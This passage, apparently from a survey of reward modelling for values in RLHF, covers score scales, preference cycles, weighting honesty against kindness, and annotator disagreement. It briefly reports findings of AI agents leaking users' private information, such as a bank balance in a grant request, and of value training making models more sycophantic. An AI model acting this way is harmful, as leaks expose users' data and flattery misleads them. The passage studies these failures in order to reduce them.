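Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predictions stay the same, and the constant can differ between prompts. Scores of 1.2 for B and 0 for A fit the labels exactly as well as −13.8 and −15. A score can therefore show how a response compares with others to the same prompt, but not whether it is honest. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard benchmark, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the rejected one in its pair as the chosen one.

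This does no harm when the policy is trained, because training compares responses to the same prompt. It matters if a developer discards every response that scores below some threshold, or uses the scores to check whether an assistant is more honest with authors than with patients.

Sun and colleagues propose having annotators compare responses to different prompts, which would put all the scores on one scale. In their experiments this produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. But the labels came from an existing reward model, which already scored every response on a single scale. People might find such comparisons hard, for example when judging whether B is more honest about a manuscript than another reply is about a rash.

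The units are arbitrary too. Suppose the true difference in honesty between two responses is d, and annotators pick the more honest one with probability σ(k·d), where k measures their consistency. The fit recovers only the product k·d. For the same two responses, the gap would be 2.9 instead of 1.2 if a more careful group chose B 95 times out of 100, and zero if annotators guessed at random.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with responses whose true quality follows a normal distribution. When the annotators' consistency, k, times the standard deviation of quality is 1, about 67% of labels match the true order. Doubling either k or the standard deviation raises this to 78%, and it's impossible to tell from the labels alone which one changed.

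As a result, two reward models for honesty can rank all responses identically and still train different policies. Doubling every gap between scores has the same effect as halving the penalty β that keeps the policy near its starting point. Differences in gap size also make it risky to add up scores for several values.

The 77 to 23 split could arise because all 100 annotators found the choice close, or because 77 were certain of B and 23 were equally certain of A. The score gap is 1.21 in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify such groups of annotators, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

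### Ratings instead of comparisons

Annotators can instead rate each response on a scale, and the network can be trained to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the two approaches on the same responses. Its annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, and also said which of two responses they preferred and how strongly. The researchers trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested each one on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher.

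| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons score almost the same on RewardBench. The researchers conclude that the format matters less than using all the information annotators give, including the strength of their preferences. Differences of half a point mean little, because the researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose the learning rate and the final version of each model. The benchmark tests general quality, safety and reasoning, so it doesn't show which format would be better for honesty.

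Ratings and comparisons seem to contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A second stage of training on the annotators' comparisons raised the score to 93.7, while using comparisons derived from the ratings gave 92.9, no better than training on ratings alone.

Ratings also have a scale with a fixed meaning, which comparisons lack. A predicted 4 means "perfectly helpful" whatever the prompt, so a developer can set a threshold. But annotators have to use the scale in the same way, and Christiano and colleagues found that people are less consistent at this than at choosing between two options. For a value such as honesty, it may be worth collecting both ratings and comparisons.

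### Where a single number may fail

The first premise can be checked. Suppose 77% of annotators call B more honest than A, and 77% call a third response, C, more honest than B. The two score gaps add up to 2.42, so about 92% should call C more honest than A. If only 70% do, the ranking may be right but the Bradley–Terry gaps are wrong. If fewer than half do, the preferences form a cycle and no set of scores can reproduce them.

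*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) states the problem formally. If most people prefer y to x, z to y, and x to z, a reward function would need r(x) < r(y) < r(z) < r(x), which is impossible. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* traces such cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate. Honesty has several attributes. Suppose the author receives three further responses:

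- D mentions every problem with the book but greatly exaggerates how certain it is that publishers will refuse it.
- E mentions most of the problems and judges the chances carefully, but hides behind euphemisms.
- F bluntly mentions only the worst problem and is roughly right about the chances.

| Response | Completeness | Accuracy about the chances | Plainness |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Best | Worst | Middle |
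| E | Middle | Best | Worst |
| F | Worst | Middle | Best |

Suppose responses D, E and F rank in that order on one criterion, in the order E, F, D on a second, and in the order F, D, E on a third. An annotator who picks whichever response wins on two of the three criteria prefers D to E, E to F, and F to D. The same cycle, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox, appears in the pooled labels if each annotator ranks consistently by one criterion and a third of the annotators use each. Each majority is then two to one, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

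*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human preference data, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes them as often present when feedback comes from varied people. Neither paper measures how common cycles are in judgements of honesty, and the usual training data could hardly show it. If each response appears in only one comparison, the data can't contain a cycle. When annotators rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, each person has to put them in a consistent order.

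Asking a narrower question can remove some cycles. Each column of the table gives a clear ranking of D, E and F, so the first premise is more plausible for "which response is plainer?" than for "which is more honest?" The developer then has to combine three scores.

Incomparable options can lead to wrong predictions even without a cycle. Suppose annotators split evenly on whether the gentle reply or the brusque but practical one described earlier is kinder. They also split evenly between the brusque reply and a slightly warmer version of the gentle one, although 90% call the warmer version kinder than the original. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that 76% will call the warmer version kinder than the original, instead of 90%, and that 64% will call it kinder than the brusque reply, instead of 50%. Knox and colleagues let people answer "can't tell"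 as well as "same", which separates incomparable options from ties, but they left the "can't tell" answers out of their analysis.

### Whether people choose by reward or by regret

Knox and colleagues question what the fitted score measures. The standard method assumes that people comparing short clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

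In a test of the two models, 50 people made 1,812 choices between clips of a van making deliveries on a small grid. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made, so the regret model described their choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. When there were few labels, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned with the standard model, but with many labels both led to near-optimal behaviour.

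The objection is weaker for complete answers to a single prompt. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), shows that the usual method of fine-tuning language models is the same under the regret model, except that the score is interpreted as how far a response falls short of the best possible one. For a one-off question, the two interpretations differ by a per-prompt constant that the labels don't determine anyway.

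The difference matters in a longer conversation, where an annotator might choose B because it is likely to lead to a useful discussion of revisions. The score would then mix the response's honesty with its expected consequences. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to unfinished reasoning, which they argue people judge by where they expect it to lead. Their regret-based training method brought consistent gains on mathematical benchmarks and human preference data.

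Developers can also partly control how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people to follow a particular preference model brought their choices closer to it. Rewording the question also helped, though the effect was significant only in some settings. Developers who want a score for honesty could therefore train annotators to judge the response itself and ignore what might follow.

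### Models that allow cycles or uncertainty

A general preference model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, as described in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, each response gets two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow. If the arrows for y and y′ are (a, b) and (a′, b′), the probability that people prefer y is σ(ab′ − ba′). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of ab′ − ba′, so the two probabilities sum to 1. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, can reproduce the two-to-one cycle of D, E and F exactly. To compare every pair among 100 responses, the network processes each response only once, whereas a network that takes in two responses at a time has to run 4,950 times.

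In a cycle, however, no response is best, so Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat more than half the time. For D, E and F, such a policy would give each response a third of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) favours a mixture in such cases because always giving one response would hide the lack of agreement. This is a reasonable way to train an assistant, but it gives up the first premise, because the developer has a prediction for every pair but no measure of how honest D is.

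*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps a scale but gives each response a probability distribution over scores, and it shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case. A distribution can distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides people. Distributions can also produce mild cycles. Suppose D is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, E to score 1, 6 or 8, and F to score 3, 5 or 7. If the scores are independent, D beats E, E beats F, and F beats D, each with probability 5/9. All three average 5, though, so a developer who trains on the average again gets a three-way tie.

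### Whether the formula matters

Sun and colleagues defend single scores but argue that such scores don't require the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula holds if each annotator perceives each response's true score plus a personal error and picks the response with the higher total, and if the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. On Thurstone's model, the honesty gap is 0.74 instead of 1.21, and the kindness gap is 0.39 instead of 0.62. The ratio between the models is about 1.6 for both gaps, so for these pairs the choice of formula hardly matters apart from the units. It matters most for near-unanimous pairs, which have the largest gaps. When 99% of annotators agree, the gap is 2.3 on Thurstone's model and 4.6 on Bradley–Terry, a ratio of 2.

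Sun and colleagues argue that, to choose the best response, a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. They call this order consistency and show that a model that reproduces nearly all of the labels will usually have the true order too. The guarantee requires agreement with more than 85% of labels, which no reward model can reach if annotators typically split 77 to 23.

In their experiments, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether a response had won its comparison, without showing it the other response, and used the classifier's output as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with simulated labels, the classifier generally selected better responses than a Bradley–Terry model did, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

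This weakens the case for the formula but does not affect the first premise. Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a true score, so their method also fails on a cycle. They also judged each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses, which depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between them. With β at 0.5, doubling the honesty gap from 1.21 to 2.42 does not change the ranking but raises the factor multiplying the odds of B over A from about 11 to about 126.

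## Scoring several values and weighing them against each other

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so a developer who wants an assistant to be both honest and kind has to combine the two values at some point. Annotators can combine them in their heads when they pick the better response, or the developer can score each value separately and add up the scores with weights. Separate scores make the trade-off visible, but the total depends on how much each reward model's scores vary as well as on the weights, and that variation may have little to do with anyone's values.

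### One score, separate models or several outputs

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model for Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant on pooled comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The balance between the two values depended on how many comparisons of each kind the data contained, since nobody set explicit weights. A developer who wanted a more cautious assistant therefore had to change the data and train again.

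A reward model trained on pooled preference data can also learn to weigh a value in a way nobody intended. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, combined four public preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and used a language model to list the values each response expressed. In 31,483 pairs, only one of the two responses expressed honesty, and in 55% of these pairs it was the rejected one. The annotators didn't necessarily dislike honesty, since they may have preferred a useful answer to a frank refusal. But training a reward model on these overall choices would do little to make it reward honesty.

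In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, also from 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues scored rules separately to train DeepMind's Sparrow. They wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. Some annotators chose the best response in a conversation. Others received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and marked whether it had. One reward model was trained to predict the preferences. Another took the text of a rule and the conversation as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. The researchers combined the preference score and the rule estimates into one reward.

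Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University trained two models for *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators compared each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements trained a "cost" model. The language model was then trained to increase its reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

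ArmoRM, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), uses a single network with 19 outputs, each of which predicts ratings of one attribute, such as honesty, verbosity or safety. A second, smaller network takes the prompt as input and sets the weights for adding up the outputs, so the weights can differ between a medical question and a request for a joke. The researchers trained this second network to fit overall preferences. ArmoRM needs less compute than 19 separate reward models, and a developer can see which attributes raised a response's score.

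These systems are now mostly of historical interest. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 instead trains the policy directly on value-specific data, or gives an LLM judge a rubric, a user's profile or examples of human judgements. The trade-offs between values remain. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses on five qualities, then trained seven models with direct preference optimisation. Training on the toxicity ratings alone lowered a toxicity score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.16 for training on toxicity and emotional awareness together. The combined training also raised emotional awareness no more than either set of ratings did alone.

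Arora and colleagues trained models on one value at a time, using 15 subsets of their pooled data. In each subset, the response that expressed the value was labelled as preferred, even if the original annotator had rejected it. Training for one value changed how often the models expressed others, and training for any of the 15 made them more validating and sycophantic. A developer with a separate score for each value therefore can't count on changing one value without affecting the rest.

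### A reward for privacy

*PrivacyAlign* shows in detail how to build a reward for a single value, privacy. It covers agents, which are language models that look through a user's email, calendar and files and then act, usually by sending a message. In one test case, an agent has to request a grant for a community health fair. The message from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included the organisation's bank balance, which the funder didn't need to know.

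The researchers generated the scenarios with language models and kept only those in which an agent leaked sensitive information. Each of the 1,350 scenarios has two candidate messages. Annotators marked any leaks in each message and any information the task required that was missing, then chose the better message and explained why. The researchers asked about missing information because an empty message leaks nothing. 599 people supplied 3,516 annotations.

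Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78% of the time and about omissions 76% of the time, but their agreement about omissions was only slightly more than chance. Annotators marked 16.5% of messages as omitting something, and people answering at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for leaks and 0.12 for omissions. Annotators saw only the two messages and not the files behind them, so they tended to notice a missing fact when the other message included it.

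The researchers turned these annotations into a reward in two ways:

- **A judge with annotations.** An LLM judge receives the task, the two original messages, everything the annotators said about them, and two new messages to compare. Nobody trains the judge.
- **A trained reward model.** A small language model learns from all the annotations to predict leaks and preferences, then compares new messages without seeing any annotations. The researchers left out the omission labels because there were too few positive ones.

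In both cases the policy writes four messages for each prompt, and the judge or reward model compares every pair on a scale from −2 to +2. A message's reward is its average margin over the other three. The reward therefore measures how private a message is relative to the others, so the same message would earn more among poor alternatives than among good ones. To discourage near-empty messages, the researchers also subtract up to 4 points from any message less than half the average length of the two originals.

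The table gives the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model from Nvidia. A message is clean if it neither leaks nor omits anything. The string-matching reward, from earlier work, checks whether listed pieces of information appear in the message.

| Reward used in training | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| String matching | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
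| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The trained reward model and the judge cut leaks by about the same amount, but the policy trained on the reward model also left out more of what the task required. The researchers suggest that this reward model had learned much more about leaks than about omissions. Leaving a value out of the labels can have a similar effect to giving it a low weight. The reward model had done well on held-out pairs, picking the preferred message 83% of the time, compared with 52% before training.

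The judge with annotations produced the highest clean rate for all three models the researchers trained. This result depended on the annotations, because the same judge made the policies worse without them. But this approach requires human annotations for every training prompt.

The best small model still leaked or omitted something in two-thirds of its messages, whereas GPT-5.5, without this training, avoided both in 63%. The evaluation also used LLM judges that were given human annotations, so it resembled the reward that did best. The researchers checked such judges against their own labels for 60 messages. When the judges saw annotations only for the other message in a pair, their average kappa for leaks was 0.54, compared with 0.62 for a majority vote of the annotators.

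### Weights and the units problem

The usual way to represent a person's value system is to give each of m values a positive weight, w₁ to wₘ, with the weights adding up to 1. A response's total score is the weighted sum of its scores on those values.

In the manuscript example, 77 of 100 annotators called B more honest and 65 called A kinder, which gave score gaps of about 1.2 and 0.6. If an author gives honesty a weight of 0.2 and kindness a weight of 0.8, B's lead on honesty is worth 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and A's lead on kindness is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so A scores higher overall.

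The developer improves the guidelines for the honesty question by explaining that leaving out a serious problem counts as misleading. More annotators choose B, and its lead on honesty grows.

| Annotators who call B more honest | Honesty gap | B's weighted lead on honesty | A's weighted lead on kindness | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 of 100 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.48 | A |
| 93 of 100 | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 | B, barely |
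| 97 of 100 | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.48 | B |

The assistant would now recommend the other response, even though the author's values, the two responses and the kindness labels haven't changed.

This happens because a Bradley–Terry gap equals the true difference d multiplied by the annotators' consistency k. The difference between two responses' totals is therefore

w₁k₁d₁ + w₂k₂d₂ + … + wₘkₘdₘ

So each value's effective weight is w times k. Values count for more than the author intended when they are easy to judge, and for less when they are hard to judge. Regularisation and the length of training also change the size of the gaps. Agreement is sometimes evidence of how bad a lie is, since a lie that everybody notices may well be worse than one that divides people, but here agreement rose only because the instructions became clearer.

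Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' supplement to their study of Swiss train passengers gives an example in which the scale causes a worse problem. Applied to the manuscript, B scores 1 on honesty and 0 on kindness, A scores 0 on honesty and 1 on kindness, and response H, which hints at the flaw in the middle of its praise, scores 0.3 on both. An author who likes B best, then A, then H can have weights of 0.6 for honesty and 0.4 for kindness, which give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

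If H's kindness score rises to 0.7, the rankings on honesty and kindness stay the same, but no weights can represent this author's preferences any more. H's total is now 0.3 times B's total plus 0.7 times A's, so it always lies between them and H can never come last. Both sets of scores agree perfectly with any comparisons of honesty or kindness, but only the original scores can be weighted to match this author's preferences.

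### Normalisation and constraints

One remedy is to divide each score by the typical size of its gaps on a fixed set of responses. If honesty gaps are usually about 1.5, B's lead of 1.2 becomes 0.8. If clearer guidelines make every honesty gap 2.9 times as wide, the typical gap grows by the same factor, so B's lead is still 0.8 and the author's choice doesn't change.

However, the result now depends on the reference set. In a set of customer-service replies that are nearly all honest, the typical honesty gap might be only 0.3. B's honesty lead would then become 4 and, with a weight of 0.2, contribute 0.8, enough to outweigh A's 0.48 if the kindness scores don't change. Clearer guidelines are also unlikely to widen all honesty gaps equally. Guidelines about omissions would affect the comparison of A and B more than a comparison of two exaggerations, and dividing every gap by the same number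 can't correct for that difference.

The fixed reference texts that Kim and colleagues use keep a value's scores stable from one evaluation to the next, but someone still has to judge how many points on one value should offset a point on another.

When a value has a minimum acceptable level, the developer can use that level as a constraint instead of setting an exchange rate. In the manuscript example, the developer could require that a response not mislead the author, then choose the kindest response that passes. If A fails, its kindness can't compensate. Doubling all the honesty scores doesn't change which responses pass if the threshold is zero.

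Ordinary comparisons don't say where zero is, however. This is why the annotators for *Safe RLHF* also marked each response as safe or unsafe. The cost model uses these labels to place harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × average cost

and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. So λ is still a weight, but the limit determines it. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe responses can offset a few harmful ones.

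Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, applied a limit to individual responses. It used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was based on the safety score if the prompt was a known safety risk or that score fell below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then rescaled the chosen score. Limiting each response protects safety more strictly, but it adds a threshold that someone has to choose.

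### Learning weights from people's choices

Developers can also fit the weights to choices people make between values. If the honesty scores become 2.9 times as large, the fitted weight for honesty shrinks to compensate. The author's weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would become about 0.08 and 0.92, and A would still win. But the developer has to refit the weights after every change to the scores, and someone comparing the old and new weights might wrongly conclude that the author now cares less about honesty.

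In the train study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used this approach on the real choices of their 388 travellers. They assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They then looked for groups of travellers with similar weights, using a procedure that repeats two steps:

1. Assign each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices.
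2. Adjust each group's weights, and the value scores that all the groups share, to improve the predictions.

Agreement with the value labels takes priority. Whenever it falls below the best level reached so far, the procedure increases the penalty for disagreement, much as *Safe RLHF* raises λ. The procedure also occasionally makes random changes, such as adding or removing a group, to avoid settling on a poor solution too early.

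The researchers measure success by representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the share of a traveller's choices that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged over travellers. Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups would choose differently. A low figure suggests that one of those groups is unnecessary.

A single set of weights for everybody reached a representativeness of 80.7%. Using separate weights for two groups raised it to 81.5%, and using them for three groups raised it to 84.5%. The researchers' formula for balancing representativeness against conciseness favoured two groups, but they chose three because two hardly improved on one. Conciseness with three groups was about 43%. The table shows averages over ten runs.

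| Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups differ in ways that make sense on trip purpose, income and car ownership, although the procedure wasn't given any of this information. In the group that puts the most weight on time, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. The cost group had twice the usual share of shoppers, lower incomes and fewer cars.

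Differences in weights between groups are easier to interpret than the weights themselves, because all the groups use the same scores. A weight of 0.92 on comfort doesn't mean comfort makes up 92% of what these people care about, because training determined the range of the network's comfort scores.

A further experiment shows how much the scale matters. When the researchers fitted the value scores first and then looked for the best single set of weights, representativeness was 75.0%. Fitting scores and weights together raised it to 80.7%. Both sets of scores agreed perfectly with the value labels, so the labels alone did not determine how well the scores would predict choices. Some of the improvement may have come from the comfort score also reflecting other reasons for choosing a route.

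Predicting choices conflicted with keeping the values meaningful. Without the mechanism that prioritised the value labels, representativeness rose to 89.5%, but the "time" score matched only 64% of the labels for time. An ordinary reward model with no separate values reached 96.4%, and its internal scores matched about half of the value labels or fewer. The 96.4% may partly reflect memorisation, because every traveller compared different routes. It still suggests that three simple values and a set of weights leave out much of what decided these choices.

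### Groups in simulated societies

In their follow-up study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn weights, groups and policies together, so they can test whether the weights lead to the right behaviour. All the people in the study are simulated, and their true weights are known. The firefighter simulation has 15 people with five value systems. A second simulation has 28 people with 14 value systems, who judge how a car crossing a road grid should balance reaching its destination, keeping pedestrians safe and giving a smooth ride.

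The experiment compared three methods. The static method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while the new method keeps collecting labels as the policies train. An existing method also collects labels during training, but it can request preferences under any set of weights, which a real person could hardly provide.

| Method | Firefighters: choices predicted | Firefighters: groups found | Car: choices predicted | Car: groups found |
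|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.5% | 2 | 77.1% | 1 to 5 |
| Existing | 92.2% | 2 to 4 | 89.0% | 5 to 9 |
| New | 96.8% | 4 or 5 | 90.8% | 4 to 6 |

The new method predicted choices best and came close to the true number of firefighter groups. In the car simulation it summarised 14 value systems in about five groups and still predicted 91% of choices. Although the static method produced the useless policies described earlier, it predicted the firefighters' choices nearly as well as the existing method did.

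Even with the new method, two groups with different preferences sometimes ended up with the same policy. In the firefighter simulation, fewer than half of the groups' policies were among the best possible trade-offs, where improving on one value means losing on another, although most came close. The method also needs a lot of feedback, and the researchers say real applications would need to ask fewer questions. The simulated people answered every question perfectly according to fixed weights.

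### Steering scores towards a stated profile

A developer can also describe a user's values in words and ask a reward model to apply them, instead of fitting weights. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers built 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or long. Each full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. In 165,888 comparisons, four LLM judges and two trained reward models had to pick the response that suited the user.

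The best model chose correctly 42% of the time with no profile and about 75% with the full profile. A strong judge given only the statements relevant to the question was correct more than 99% of the time, but the researchers had kept only conversations on which a strong judge succeeded under those conditions. The comparison therefore shows that these models struggled to find and apply the relevant facts in a long profile, not that they can nearly always apply a value once they have the right fact. The six models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

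Ghate and colleagues also tested cases in which one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. If the instructions didn't say which mattered more, all six models chose style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. This preference persisted when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the number of value statements didn't cause it. When a written profile doesn't state priorities, the model decides how much each preference counts, and these models gave style too much weight for anyone who cares more about values. Stating the priority helped, but accuracy didn't exceed 75%.

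In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim and colleagues prompted ten models to express 32 values at strengths from −2 (strongly reject) to +2 (strongly value), then used value scores to measure how the responses changed. The same requested strength had different effects on different models. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a lot in both directions, whereas Claude 4 and Microsoft's Phi-4 hardly moved when told to reject values such as benevolence.

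They also built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of an American opinion survey. Prompting with these profiles, rather than only naming the group, improved predictions of each group's most common answer by about one to five percentage points on average.

Models responded less predictably when asked to express several values at once. When two values were similar, models expressed them in roughly the requested proportions. When the values were opposed, such as conformity and hedonism, they tended to follow one request at the expense of the other. When told to strongly reject two opposed values, they often expressed much less of one, while the other barely changed or rose slightly. With five values at strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result, and negative requests mostly weakened values without reversing them. For example, a model told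 to value universalism strongly and reject benevolence strongly usually ended up close to neutral on benevolence.

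## What a human label records

The argument's second premise is that preference labels record honesty. An annotator who picks B may have noticed that A hides the flaw, liked B's length, or had no opinion and clicked to get to the next task, and the label is the same in each case.

### How a label is made

Developers often buy labels from specialist vendors. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes a typical contract worth about $500,000. The labels arrive in batches, and the buyer discards much of the first few batches while working out what to ask for. Contracts often forbid developers from publishing the data, so most public knowledge comes from a few research datasets and from papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022.

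Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that OpenAI and Anthropic chose their annotators differently. OpenAI tested applicants partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Anthropic picked people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and didn't select for agreement. It banned only a few annotators, whose work was very poor.

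Annotators then receive written guidelines, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI published its guidelines for InstructGPT and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. The guidelines contain pages of advice on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. Both companies also discussed hard cases with annotators in a shared chat.

The comparison screen usually shows the conversation and two responses. Anthropic's early version had an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint, so annotators had to favour one response. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, let them choose a tie. Most developers reduce these answers to a winner and a loser before training.

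To check quality, developers can mix in pairs they have already labelled, or give the same pair to several annotators and measure how often they agree.

### How often annotators agree

People comparing the same pair of responses often disagree about which is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons. Guessing would have produced 50% agreement. If every pair had one right answer, and researchers and crowdworkers found it independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group was right about 75% of the time. Wu later had 50 people compare 20 pairs each from the same dataset, and their choices matched the original labels only 56% of the time.

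In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compare each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rate both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the difference between a person's two ratings shows which response they prefer. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

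Those annotators were judging overall quality, but narrower questions don't always produce better agreement. In the privacy annotations described earlier, people agreed fairly well about leaks but hardly more than chance about omissions. Response A's fault is an omission, which annotators may easily miss if they see the two replies without the manuscript.

### What the annotator's judgement is for

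The right way to handle disagreement among annotators depends on why the developer is asking for their labels. Coyne distinguishes three purposes, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Suppose again that 77 of 100 annotators call B more honest and 23 choose A.

Under extension, annotators stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every pair, so the correct label is the one the developers would have given. If the developers regard a misleading omission as dishonest, the 23 are wrong, and the developers can correct those labels or stop using those annotators. They can also overrule the other 77 if they agree with the 23. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

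If labels are treated as evidence, annotators tell developers something they don't already know, perhaps a fact such as whether A leaves the author with a false belief about the book. The developers should find out whether the 23 annotators missed the flaw, and they might trust experienced editors more than other annotators. Taking a majority vote can also help. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, the majority of 101 annotators is right about 98% of the time. But if the flaw is so easy to miss that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

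Annotators' labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks. If the developers want to know what the public counts as honest, the answer is the full 77 to 23 split, and removing the minority would make it less accurate.

In the authority model, the annotators decide the outcome. Coyne compares them to a small legislature that has standing to decide because its members are a random and representative sample of the public. Under majority rule, B wins, and the developers have a reason to accept this even if they disagree. A fair procedure might also give extra weight to a minority group. Ordinary crowdworkers don't have this standing, and developers can't claim that the public decided if they drop annotators who disagree with them.

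The second premise fits only some of these purposes. It fits evidence best. Coyne recommends using labels as evidence when a standard holds independently of what anyone believes, and whether A misled the author is a question of this kind. Labels used for extension record honesty as the developers understand it. If the purpose is authority, they record a decision, so a score trained on them predicts how a vote would go. Coyne recommends extension or authority for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, and whether an assistant may spare a hobbyist's feelings is closer to these.

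Coyne therefore advises developers to split annotation into separate questions and to choose the annotators, instructions and method of aggregation for each. Instructions often leave the purpose of the annotation unclear. OpenAI told its annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which one person could read as a question about company policy and another as a question about their own views. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement between annotators, which is plausible but which he has not tested.

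### Whether the annotator had a preference

Sometimes an annotator has no settled judgement to give. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens in RLHF. They divide annotators' responses into four kinds, which the manuscript example can illustrate.

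| Kind of response | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but has to answer | Picks B at random |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Picks B after thinking about rejection letters, but would have picked A after thinking about the author's confidence |
| Measurement artefact | The task or a misreading distorts the answer | Skims both replies and doesn't see that B names a flaw |
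| Genuine preference | The annotator has a fairly stable view | Picks B again next month, even if the question has a new wording |

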